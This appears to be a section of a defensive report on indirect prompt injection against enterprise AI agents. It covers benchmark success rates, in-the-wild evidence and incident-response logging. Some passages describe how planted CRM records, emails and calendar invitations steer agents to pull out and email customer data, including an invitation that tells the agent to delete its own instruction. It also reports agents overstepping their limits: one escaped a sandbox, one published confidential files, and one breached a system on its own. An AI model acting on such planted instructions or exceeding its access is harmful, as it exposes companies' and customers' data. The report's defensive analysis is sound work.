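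Other Copilot flaws became public in 2026. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot+28* (2026) describes one from March in which instructions in emails or files could manipulate Copilot's summaries to help with phishing. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26129* (2026) records another from May that could disclose information, but does not state how an attacker would gain access. More disclosures don't necessarily mean that the product got worse, since they could equally result from more people looking for flaws.

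On balance, Cato is right about the central weakness and somewhat unfair about the rest. Microsoft fixes individual attack routes, sometimes quickly, but emails from outsiders could still direct Copilot more than a year after EchoLeak. Like those who found the CRM attacks, Cato sells AI security products.

The new features may matter more than the old flaw to a company that already uses such an assistant. An approval given in early 2025 covered a product with fewer ways to send data out. Unless someone has since reviewed the list of ways data can leave, the company has never decided whether an assistant that reads email from strangers should also be able to create files and run code.

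## Estimating how often a planted record succeeds

Researchers who disclose an attack rarely report how many of their attempts failed. To estimate how often planted records succeed, testers run an agent many times on material that contains them and count the results:

*attack success rate = attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal ÷ all attempts*

The success rate depends heavily on what the tester counts as success. Suppose a tester plants 100 leads, one per run, for the leads agent to read. In 40 runs, the agent looks up records the employee never asked about. In 12 of those, it then calls the email tool with an outside address. The company's mail system blocks seven of the messages, so data leaves in five runs. The tester could accurately report a success rate of 40%, 12% or 5%.

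Published tests also differ in what they count as success. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, counted an attack as successful once the attacker's target, such as an email address, appeared in a call to a tool that can act, even if no data arrived anywhere. SafeClawArena, the benchmark in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, checks nine output channels for marked credentials. These include the agent's memory and a log file, so some attacks it counts as successful would leave the data inside the company.

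The number of tries matters a lot too. VentureBeat gives Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. When the agent worked through a graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single try and 78.6% within 200 tries. With extra safeguards, the figure for 200 tries fell to 57.1%. In a coding environment, it was 0%.

An attacker who adapts to the target succeeds more often than one who sends fixed text. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, for example, saw ready-made injections fail every time and an automated attacker nearly always succeed. A success rate measured with a fixed set of attacks is therefore a poor estimate of how often a determined attacker would succeed.

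### FrontierBreach

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* is the published test closest to ordinary office work. PromptArmor, which found the Slack AI flaw, used an automated pipeline to insert attacks into professional tasks from GDPval, a collection OpenAI released in 2025. The attacks are based on ones that PromptArmor's researchers discovered in real products. The tasks are long and specialised, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The attacker's goals include stealing data, installing ransomware and manipulating systems without permission. PromptArmor checks the outcome with fixed rules rather than with another language model.

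It tested 22 models, all at a medium setting for how much they reason before acting. Half of them appear here:

| Model | Attack success rate | Margin (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 22.4% | ±5.9 |
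| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 51.4% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

PromptArmor reports an average success rate of 34.9% across the 21 models it originally tested. Adding Gemini 4 Carbon lowers the average to 33.4%. Neither average is much use to a company that has chosen a model, because the rates for the best and worst models differ by a factor of nearly 40.

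Newer models usually did better than their predecessors. OpenAI's rate fell from 33.3% to 7.6% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and xAI's fell from 91.4% to 33.3% between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7. But Moonshot's rose from 31.4% to 50.0% between Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a company can't assume that an upgrade makes its agent safer.

The leaderboard gives percentages but not the number of trials. All 22 rates correspond to a whole number of successes out of 210: five for Gemini 4 Carbon, 16 for GPT-6 Astra, 21 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 192 for Grok 4.5. The margins of error are also about as wide as 210 trials would produce, so each rate almost certainly comes from 210 trials.

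A note beside the results reads "k=5" without defining k. It most likely means that PromptArmor ran 42 test cases five times each. If so, the uncertainty is larger than the margins of error suggest, because five runs of the same case tend to end the same way. The five successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon could even all come from one case. Alternatively, PromptArmor may have given the attacker five tries at each of 210 cases and counted a case as a success if any try worked. The success rate per try against Carbon would then be only about 0.5%. Anyone using these figures in a risk estimate should ask PromptArmor which meaning is correct.

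PromptArmor has a commercial interest in the results, since its business is security and compliance for AI applications and agents, according to a hiring profile on Zero G Talent. It also advertises FrontierBreach as having the leading success rates against every provider's top models, so it had a strong reason to select attacks that work. The rates are best read as what a well-informed attacker might achieve, and they are probably too high for a stranger who copies an old injection into a web form. PromptArmor's interest matters less when comparing models, because it tested them all on the same benchmark.

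The figures are a limited guide to a company's risk of data leaks for two more reasons. The rates combine theft with ransomware and other goals, and a model may resist some goals better than others. The rates may also depend on the reasoning setting. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025), which tested 31 models with 194,331 attacks collected from the public, found that more reasoning improved security and that model size made no consistent difference. Companies that run these models at a higher reasoning setting might see lower rates than PromptArmor did.

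### What the laboratories report

AI laboratories publish their own results in system cards, which explain how they tested a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests of indirect injection.

The first uses GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. Its indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% of the time against the later GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so Astra had already trained against a similar attacker, and its score probably overstates its resistance. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) cautions against reading the 3.77% as the probability of a breach in live use.

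The security company Gray Swan supplied the second test, a set of 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions. The attacks cover coding, computer use and tool use, with goals such as stealing or destroying data. Given 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded against Astra 8.5% of the time and against Sol 27.0%. OpenAI ran this test on a version of Astra with safeguards enabled.

A rate for 15 attempts can be turned into a rough rate for one. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p*, then

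*1 − (1 − p)¹⁵ = 0.085*

which gives a *p* of about 0.6% for Astra, and the same sum gives 2.1% for Sol. These are minimum estimates. Some scenarios are easier to attack than others, and extra attempts add little in a scenario where the first one already worked, so the true average for a single attempt has to be higher than the formula suggests.

OpenAI has stopped reporting two older tests, including one called "Connectors", because recent models score too close to perfect for the results to be informative. The GPT-5.2 system card described the connector test as known attacks placed in a tool's output. A planted record would also reach an agent through a tool's output, but a model can do well on the test by recognising attacks that have already circulated.

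A second VentureBeat article compares Anthropic's tests with those in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, which reports a single score of 0.963 for resistance to known attacks on connectors. Anthropic tested four settings with an attacker that adapts its approach in response to the model, and published an attack success rate of 31.5% for its browser agent before safeguards. The two tests have almost nothing in common, and VentureBeat is right that their results shouldn't be ranked against each other. A buyer who compared them as failure rates of 4% and 31% would penalise Anthropic for using a harder test.

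Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Models also change quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed eight days later. PromptArmor's leaderboard includes Fable 5.2 but not GPT-6.2, and GPT-6 Astra's 7.6% may not apply to the newer model.

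### What competitions add

Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Public competitions let anyone take part, which brings in far more ideas than one company's staff could produce. In a large 2025 competition, participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. The Decoder reports that between 1.5% and 6.7% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model, and that Anthropic's Claude models were the most robust. Even so, all 22 models broke their rules on most of the forbidden behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts.

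Gray Swan has since studied whether an attack that works on one model also works on others. It reran each of 2,679 successful attacks from a later competition on 13 models. According to Gray Swan, attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of the 13, worked on the other models 44–81% of the time. Attacks that had succeeded against weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones.

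An attacker doesn't need access to a company's agent to prepare. They can develop a text against a strong model that anyone can rent, then plant it in the company's CRM with a fair chance that it works on the first try. A test that assumes the attacker knows nothing about the target may therefore underestimate the success rate.

Competition results can also overstate the danger. Participants keep trying until something works, and organisers who build a benchmark from the entries keep the attacks that succeeded. Gray Swan sells automated attack tools and security tests, so it too gains when models look breakable. But participants can invent new attacks, so a competition is a better guide to what a skilled human attacker could do than any fixed list of attacks.

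### AgentDojo and the academic tests

PromptArmor argues that existing benchmarks rely on simplified scenarios and on attacks that no longer work against the best models. AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich released in 2024, is the best known of these older benchmarks. Each of its 629 security cases combines an ordinary request, such as paying a bill or summarising messages, with an attacker's instruction in a tool's output. After each run, a program checks separately whether the agent did the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's.

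Measuring both was important because an agent that refuses to do anything would never leak a record but would be useless. Researchers still use AgentDojo to compare defences under identical conditions, as Alhindi did with GPT-4o mini. However, it has become a poor guide to current risk. Its standard attacks have been public for two years, so developers can train against them, and its agents run in software written for the benchmark.

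SafeClawArena avoids that last problem by running its 406 tasks on real agent platforms. These are OpenClaw, an always-on assistant with access to a user's files, passwords and outside services, and two versions of it with stronger security. The benchmark covers four kinds of attack: indirect injection, malicious add-ons, tampering with the agent's memory, and leaks through outgoing messages. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* reports overall attack success rates from 20% to 70%, depending on the model and the platform. Even Claude Opus 4.6, the most consistent model, leaked credentials or otherwise failed in about 22% of tasks, far above the rates in most system cards.

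Rashidi's much smaller study helps to explain why an attack may fail. It used 20 scenarios with tasks such as scheduling, file access and email, and each task needed three tool calls. With GPT-4o mini, attacks succeeded in 60% of cases when the planted text was in the first tool's output, 20% when it was in the second's and 10% when it was in the third's. The model often never saw the planted text in the later outputs, so the lower rates don't necessarily mean that it became more careful as it went along. When the text was in the second tool's output, the agent finished its task before calling that tool in 13 of 20 runs. It saw the text in the other seven and obeyed it in four.

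A low attack success rate can therefore mean that the agent resisted the instruction or never encountered it. Only resistance would protect a company whose agent always reads the planted record, as the leads agent does. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0% in every position, partly because it resisted and partly because it called fewer tools. Rashidi calculates that, with 20 runs per position, a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%.

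*Breaking Agent Backbones* takes a different shortcut by presenting a model with one moment from an agent's work and grading the next step. Snyk's *How We Evaluate Model Risk* objects that this misses a harmful tool call that comes three steps later or reaches the same result through another tool. Snyk sells security software, but the objection is sound because an agent that reads a planted lead might run a harmless query before sending an email.

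### Why one model gets such different scores

Testers have measured GPT-5.6 Sol often enough to show how much the results can vary. The connector and function-calling figures come from a June 2026 article by the security company NeuralTrust.

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | What the attacker had | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, connectors | Known attacks | 0% |
| OpenAI, indirect injection | An automated attacker, scored per query | 3.77% |
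| OpenAI, function calling | Known attacks | 9.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Selected attacks, up to 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| PromptArmor | Attacks built into long office tasks | 33.3% |
| OpenAI, message board | Instructions on a board the agent could find | 52% |

In the message-board test, OpenAI gave Sol a browsing task without an internet connection and left a simulated message board for it to find. The board contained instructions to take actions such as revealing private information, and Sol followed them in 52% of runs. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to draw out this behaviour, so the figure reflects unfavourable conditions and isn't a typical rate.

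These results could all be correct. Sol had probably learned to recognise the attacks used in the connector test, and the attacks in the other tests were less familiar to it. Gray Swan's figure measures success within 15 attempts and would be much lower for one. PromptArmor's tasks are long, so an agent has more opportunities to act on what it has read.

Counting failures by scenario instead of by run can also change a score, even if the model behaves the same way. The AI security company Alice runs each of its scenarios three times and reports the share in which a model fails at least once. A model with a 10% chance of failing each run would score 27% on that measure if the runs were independent.

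The tests agree much better about which model is safer. GPT-6 Astra had a lower attack success rate than Sol in all four tests for which OpenAI or PromptArmor reports both models: 0.21% against 3.77%, 8.5% against 27.0%, 7.6% against 33.3%, and 0% against 52%. Someone choosing between two models can put some trust in that ranking, but the same results are a poor basis for predicting how many records a company will lose.

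### Two figures that measure something else

Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) reports that the AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ) scored 100 agents on how many ways an attacker could reach them, how much damage they could do and what defences they had. Eleven per cent landed in a group called "Fortified Leaders", agents with strong defences that attackers can reach in many ways. The headline includes the phrase "Only 11% Survive a Single Hostile Document", which suggests that 89 of the 100 agents failed when given a hostile document, but the article doesn't describe such a test.

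The 11% is therefore the share of agents with a particular profile, and it does not directly measure how many would obey a planted record. The other 89% did not necessarily fail anything. As Tech Times describes the 11%, the group would exclude an agent with very few ways for an attacker to get in, although such an agent might be the safest of all. The review could still help a company compare products, but its figure does not belong in an estimate of attack success.

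Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) reports November 2026 results from Cyberhaven, a seller of data security software, in which agents disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 simulated tasks. The agents, which ran on five models, had to write and publish a report on six months of product performance. They could read internal files that included board papers and customer data. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download, disclosed something in 57 of 60 runs, and the other two did so in 30 of 40.

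As Business Quarter describes it, the experiment involved no attacker. The agents had permission to read the files and to publish, and they published too much, often after recognising that the material was confidential. If they asked for authorisation, the simulated user told them to use their own judgement. In 69 of the 87 cases, the agent never raised the relevant material with the user, and in 54 it published before the user had replied. Cyberhaven tested one simulated company and one task, so 87% isn't a general rate even for accidental disclosure.

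OpenAI measured a similar problem in simulated workplaces where unclear instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions made mistakes likely. GPT-6 Astra caused data exfiltration in 4.3% of cases, and in 4.5% when it had a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, which users get by default. The same policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 14.1% to 8.8%.

Accidental disclosure can inflate the success rate measured in an attack test. If an agent leaks data in 5% of ordinary runs and in 8% of runs with a planted record, the planted record explains only about three of those eight points. A good test therefore includes runs with nothing planted. Rashidi did this and found no false successes in 20 runs. The company loses data whether the leak is accidental or planted, but removing strangers' text from the agent's sources would not prevent the accidental leaks that Cyberhaven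 found.

### From a rate to a forecast

Suppose an attacker plants 100 documents where the policy-search bot at Brackwell, the fictional pump maker, can find them. The bot's searches return half of them, once each. That share is a guess, since it ranged from none to all in the retrieval studies. If the attack succeeds 2.4% of the time once the bot has read a document, as with Gemini 4 Carbon in FrontierBreach, then

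*expected successes = 100 × 0.5 × 0.024 = 1.2*

The chance of at least one success is one minus the chance that all 50 attempts fail. If the attempts are independent, this is

*1 − (1 − 0.024)⁵⁰ = 0.70*

So even at the best rate on PromptArmor's leaderboard, Brackwell would have a 70% chance of at least one successful attack. At Claude Fable 5.2's 10% rate, the expected number of successful attacks rises to five, and the chance of at least one rises to 99.5%.

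| Rate per retrieved record | Source of the rate | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21% | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | 0.1 | 10% |
| 2.4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, PromptArmor | 1.2 | 70% |
| 7.6% | GPT-6 Astra, PromptArmor | 3.8 | 98% |
| 10.0% | Claude Fable 5.2, PromptArmor | 5.0 | 99.5% |

GPT-6 Astra appears twice, and Brackwell's forecast changes from 10% to 98% depending on which tester's rate is used. Sampling error alone has a similar effect. PromptArmor's margin of error for Gemini 4 Carbon is 0.2% to 4.6%, and those two rates give chances of about 10% and 91%. A forecast this sensitive can't justify a figure such as "the risk is 70%", but it does show that a low success rate per record is little reassurance when an attacker can plant as many records as they like, as a public web form usually allows.

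The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which is rarely accurate. If the attacker plants the same text many times and the model tends to treat it the same way each time, most of the attempts will succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, where all 50 attempts have the same outcome, the chance of at least one success falls from 70% to 2.4%. The expected number of successes stays at 1.2, because when the text works, all 50 attempts succeed.

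In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, repeated attempts raised the attackers' success rate, but by less than if each attempt had been independent. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At that rate, independent attempts would reach 98% within 20 tries, but the attackers reached only 78.6% after 200. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others.

Other kinds of dependence raise the risk. An attacker who learns from failures improves with each attempt, although someone who plants a record in a CRM may never find out that it failed. Gray Swan's results suggest that an attacker can also test the text beforehand on a similar model and plant only what works. And since many companies use the same few models, a text that succeeds at one company may succeed at many others in the same week. How many records attackers plant is a separate question that only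 evidence from live systems can settle.

Brackwell would also be using a product with its own filters, permissions and approval steps, while FrontierBreach ranks models. These safeguards often make a product safer than its model's score suggests. Safeguards cut the attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 78.6% to 57.1%. The most secure platform in SafeClawArena cut the rate for GPT-5.4 from 70% to 22%, partly by removing features that attackers could use.

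There is no standard reduction, however. The same platform barely helped Claude Opus 4.6 and made Gemini 3.1 Pro more vulnerable to indirect injection. A product can also be more vulnerable than the model it uses. Malicious plugins succeeded every time on the platforms without extra protection, whichever model was running, because a plugin operates inside the agent's own software and doesn't depend on the model following malicious instructions.

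The product's permissions can matter more than either. With the policy-search bot's current permissions, a 10% success rate could expose the payroll files. If its account could access only published policies, the same rate would cause little more than strange answers about annual leave.

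## Finding out whether attacks are happening in live systems

A forecast like the one for Brackwell, the fictional pump maker, depends on what attackers do in live systems. Reports of attacks "in the wild" cover very different things, from a joke on a personal website to a theft that a company has confirmed. It helps to sort the public evidence into four grades:

1. Demonstrated by researchers: someone made the attack work in a laboratory or in their own copy of a product.
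2. Found planted in the wild: someone other than a tester put instructions where a working agent could read them.
3. Seen to affect an agent: a working agent read such instructions and followed them.
4. Confirmed to have cost an organisation data: the organisation, or an investigator with access to its logs, established that data left as a result.

### What researchers have demonstrated

The disclosed attacks on Agentforce, Copilot and Gemini Enterprise all belong in the first grade, because researchers carried them out and nobody has confirmed a victim. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) collects 36 cases from February 2023 to January 2026, most of them also demonstrations. It divides an attack into seven stages, from getting instructions into the model's input to achieving the attacker's final goal. In between, an attack may persist across sessions or spread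 to other systems. None of the three cases from 2023 covered more than three stages, while 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026 covered at least four. Demonstrations have become more elaborate, but this reflects what researchers attempt and publish, and is poor evidence of how often criminals attack.

In one case in the collection, from November 2024, a person persuaded Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over $47,000. Brodt and colleagues call this the first real financial loss from such an attack. However, the attacker wrote to the agent directly instead of planting a record, and no company records leaked. The collection ends too early to include the theft of a token from the coding tool Cline in February 2026. That theft may deserve a higher grade than the demonstrations.

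Titles can make the grade of evidence hard to see. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a laboratory test of one email summariser that had no protections.

### Instructions planted on public web pages

Three security teams published results from searches of the public web in spring 2026. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that adds 2–3 billion pages a month, for phrases typical of injections. Its Gemini model then judged whether each passage looked out of place, and people checked the results. These checks were needed because most of the first matches came from articles and research about prompt injection. The real injections were mostly pranks, notes to guide AI summaries, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, and efforts to keep AI agents away. Google found only a few attempts to steal data, all crude, and the example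 it published was a website author's experiment.

Google also reports that its malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no totals, so the category could have grown from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* presents ten cases that the security company Forcepoint found on live websites. Two contained instructions for an agent to send money, and one contained instructions to reveal a secret API key. The text about the key also mentioned a "flag", the usual name for the hidden prize in a hacking exercise, so its author may have been setting a puzzle. Sewani concludes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but he doesn't show any agent carrying one out or state how many pages Forcepoint scanned.

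The third study, *Fooling AI Agents*, came from Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. It describes twelve cases. Four were attempts to make an agent spend or send money, and one was an attempt to get a company's contact data. In Unit 42's wider data, the most common aim was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). Unit 42 doesn't report how many pages these percentages are based on. Adding the two companies' cases together would double-count at least one website, which has instructions for agents to send $5,000 and appears in both reports.

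According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. But Sewani suspects organised tooling because several sites used the same template.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) provide totals that the other studies lack. They searched 1.2 billion pages, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, for 3,963 phrases and reviewed the matches. More than half of the matches were harmless. The rest were 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million searched. Targeted searches of two other sources brought the total to 15,387 injections.

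About 58% of these were meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense. Many others were meant to protect personal or copyrighted material, or to expose bots. Only 13 were meant to extract data, with nine targeting the system prompt and four targeting secrets. 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. Many website owners probably copied a well-known trick, since the most common template only requests meaningless output, though the repetition could also point to organised tooling, as Sewani suspects.

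Google, Forcepoint, and Khodayari and colleagues all searched for familiar phrases, which makes crude attacks much easier to find than careful ones. A thief who expects current models to recognise those phrases would avoid them. The finding that most injections are unsophisticated therefore partly reflects the search method, and Google warns that it may have missed uncommon wording.

The bigger limitation for a company is that all four studies cover public web pages, not CRMs, mailboxes or document repositories. Someone who wants a company's customer records would do better to fill in its lead form than to publish a web page and hope that the right agent visits. Many of the web injections target scrapers and search engines, and there is little reason to plant those in a CRM. In the Common Crawl data, the website's own operator wrote 81% of the injections, while commenters and other users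 wrote under 2%. Leads, emails and support tickets are more like the content written by users. The rate of eight pages per million could therefore be far too high or far too low for a company's own data.

### Tools for sale to criminals

Evidence from criminal forums is closer to the enterprise setting. In July 2026, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* described tools sold there that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing injections. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. Three of the four products could put text into an employee's mailbox or calendar. In a test, a generated invitation appeared in the victim's calendar before anyone accepted it. A sample PDF passed VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products, because it contained nothing harmful except the instruction.

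Proofpoint calls these tools experimental and doubts whether an agent would act on one version of the PDF. It also says that most reporting on prompt injection still comes from research rather than live attacks, and suggests that criminals have had little reason to change their methods while deceiving people works so well. An advertisement shows that a seller expects buyers, but not that the product works or that anyone has used it against a company, so this evidence falls just short of the second grade.

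*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) covered the same Proofpoint findings in August, so the July and August reports are not independent warnings.

### Whether any agent obeyed

There is very little evidence for the third grade. Unit 42's first featured case is a scam advertisement containing instructions meant to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack has worked on a deployed ad reviewer.

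Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise web pages in which they had found injections. Across 5,200 trials, compliance with the injected instructions peaked at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. The injections were real, but the agents were being tested and were not in live use. The results suggest that most existing web injections would fail, and that software that strips out a document's structure makes them more likely to work.

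In a recent case, a large company wrote the instructions. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud said in December that it would stop sending AI agents prompts that sought local data and operating instructions. The prompts were part of its measures against abuse. Because the company used injection to request data in a live system, the case belongs in at least the second grade. A higher grade would require evidence that an agent complied.

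Several other news stories involve AI agents and stolen or exposed data but no planted record:

- Townsend (2026), in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*, reports that an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and accessed personal data. The agent was the intruder.
- Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Accessed Corporate Data Without Detection, India Warns*, reports a warning from CERT-In, India's cyber security agency, about agents that had accessed confidential company data. Those agents were undergoing research or evaluation.
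- Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) covers a breach at the software company WorkOS. A researcher told WorkOS that his hacking agent had escaped from its test environment.

As of early December 2026, no organisation appears to have publicly confirmed that a planted record caused the theft of its records. A case may exist in a regulator's files or in less prominent coverage.

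| Evidence | Grade | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Product disclosures; most cases collected by Brodt and colleagues; Gibney's summariser | Demonstrated | Logs showing that someone other than a researcher used the attack |
| Tools described by Proofpoint and Underhill | Just short of planted | A generated message in a real company's mailbox |
| Web pages found by Google, Sewani, Unit 42 and Khodayari and colleagues | Planted | A working agent that read the page and obeyed |
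| Alibaba Cloud's prompts | Planted | An agent that handed over the data |
| Freysa | Affected an agent, through direct messages | Nothing, since it involved no company records |
| No public case | Cost an organisation data through a planted record | – |

These attacks work on real products. People plant instructions on public web pages, and criminals are trying to sell tools for planting them in mail and documents. It is not known whether criminals have stolen company records this way.

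Nor can anyone calculate how common such thefts are. A rate would be

*confirmed thefts ÷ connected agents that read outsiders' text*

and nobody has published the second number. There is also no public count of how many planted records such agents have read. A vendor or consultant who quotes an annual probability for enterprise agents is therefore relying on private data or guessing.

### Thefts that needed no planted record

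The large confirmed thefts of CRM data in 2025 and 2026 used stolen tokens and compromised integrations. They include the 2025 thefts through Drift, a chat product sold by Salesloft, and the breach that Underhill covers in *Klue Breach Exposes Salesforce Data at Cybersecurity Firms* (2026). Suppliers and victims confirmed these thefts, but no one has confirmed a theft that used a planted record.

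Part of the difference is probably that stolen tokens are more useful to thieves than planted records. Tokens from one supplier can open the data of hundreds of companies, and a database always runs a valid query. A planted record works only if an agent reads it, the model follows its instructions and there is a way to send the data out. Even then, it may yield only a few records each time.

Token thefts are also easier to confirm. Once a supplier knows someone has stolen its tokens, it can warn every customer, and each customer can search its CRM logs for queries made with them. Companies have no similar way to start looking for attacks that use planted records, because their own agent makes the queries, under its usual account, during an ordinary request. The lack of confirmed cases therefore reflects both what attackers prefer and what companies can notice, and nobody knows how much each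 contributes.

For someone deciding whether to connect an agent, token theft is the better documented risk, and the connector's own credentials add to it.

### What a company can see in its own logs

A company can't measure the worldwide rate, but it can check its own agents. In the leads example, where a stranger plants an instruction through a public web form, four kinds of log entry would reveal the attack:

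| Log entry | What it would contain | What would look wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A salesperson asks for a summary of the week's leads | Nothing |
| Records retrieved | The week's leads, each with its ID and text | One message reads like an order to the agent |
| Tool calls | A query for new leads, then one for existing customers | The request gave no reason for the second query |
| Outside contact | An email to an address the company has never used | It follows directly after the second query |

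None of these entries proves much alone. Agents often make extra queries for good reasons, and salespeople write to new addresses every day. The sequence reveals the attack, so investigators need a way to connect the entries. The agent's software and, where possible, the CRM and the mail system should therefore record a shared identifier for each run. If the agent uses one service account for everybody, the CRM's log shows only that the agent ran a query, and without the identifier nobody can tell whose request led to it.

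The same identifier helps distinguish an injection from a stolen token. An injected agent's queries belong to a run that an employee or an incoming message started. If the CRM shows queries under the agent's account that match no run, someone has probably stolen the agent's credentials.

The log should also keep the text the agent read, or an exact version of the record, not only the record's ID. Proofpoint found that one of the calendar invitations for sale contains a command for the agent to delete the instruction once it has finished. If that worked, an investigator who looked up the ID would find an entry with nothing suspicious in it. But keeping the text makes the log another store of customer data that the company has to protect.

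Contact with outside systems is the hardest part to record. The company's mail system will show an email, and its network logs may show an image that an employee's browser loaded. But Slack's own servers fetch link previews, and in one of the ReLeak attacks on Copilot, Microsoft's servers sent the data out. The vendor may be the only one with logs of that traffic. Before connecting an agent, a buyer should ask which of those logs customers can see and how long the vendor keeps them.

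### Why silence is weak evidence

The WorkOS breach shows how detection can depend on the volume of queries. Bot Mutiny reports that the first confirmed unauthorised access to an internal sales tool came on 25 October 2026. Five days later the agent retrieved records in bulk. WorkOS noticed an unusually high number of CRM queries, traced them to the tool and removed public access to it. An agent that follows a planted instruction and sends out a dozen customer records might never cause such a spike.

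EconoTimes' *AI Agents Read Confidential Records at Indian Firms During Testing* (2026) reports that the companies in the Indian cases learned of the access only because the model providers chose to disclose it. A criminal who planted a record would have no reason to disclose the access.

A simple calculation shows how little the absence of public cases can rule out. Suppose that each theft has the same independent chance *d* that the victim detects it, traces it to a planted record and makes it public. The chance that *N* thefts produce no public case is

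*(1 − d)ᴺ*

If *d*, the chance that a given theft becomes public, is 50%, there is only a 3% chance that five thefts would all stay secret, so a lack of public cases would be good evidence that such thefts are very rare. If *d* is 1%, there is still a 5% chance that none of nearly 300 thefts would become public. Nobody knows *d*, but it can't be high while many companies lack the logs to connect a record to what the agent did next.

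A company that has seen no attacks has some evidence that none occurred if it keeps linked logs and someone reviews them. Chat transcripts alone provide very little evidence, because the transcript of a successful attack may contain just a normal request and a good answer.

### What to do after finding a planted record

The first step is to suspend the connector, so that no request can set off the instruction again. Telling employees to stop using the agent isn't enough if incoming email can start it. The company should also suspend other agents that read the same store, at least those that can send data out.

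Next, before cleaning anything up, the company should save the agent's logs, the CRM, mail and network logs for the same period, and a full copy of the record with its author, time and source. It should immediately ask the vendor to keep its logs, which may expire. Investigators need to be careful about using AI to read this material, because a second agent could follow the same instruction. Unit 42 asks readers not to feed its article to an AI agent for this reason.

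The company can then remove the record and look for others. It should search the raw text of every connected store for similar wording, and check what else arrived from the same sender or through the same form. In a RAG system, deleting a document may leave its text in the search index until someone rebuilds the index. Brodt and colleagues distinguish instructions that take effect when a search retrieves them from instructions saved in an assistant's memory, which affect every later conversation. The company has to clear that memory separately. It should also check whatever the agent wrote after reading the record, such as emails, notes and CRM fields. In a 2024 demonstration, an email assistant that had read planted instructions copied them into the messages it sent, which could then infect other people's assistants.

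Finally, the company has to work out what the agent read and what data left the company. The logs of outside contact show the minimum loss, and everything the agent retrieved during the affected runs is the maximum. If Brackwell's CRM agent sent one email containing 12 customer records but had retrieved 400, the company knows that it lost 12 and has to find out whether the other 388 could have left by another route. If it has no retrieval logs, the maximum becomes everything the agent's account could open, which at Brackwell is the whole CRM. The maximum may determine how many customers the company has to notify. Any passwords or API keys among the records need replacing at once, even without proof that they left.

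## Choosing and testing defences

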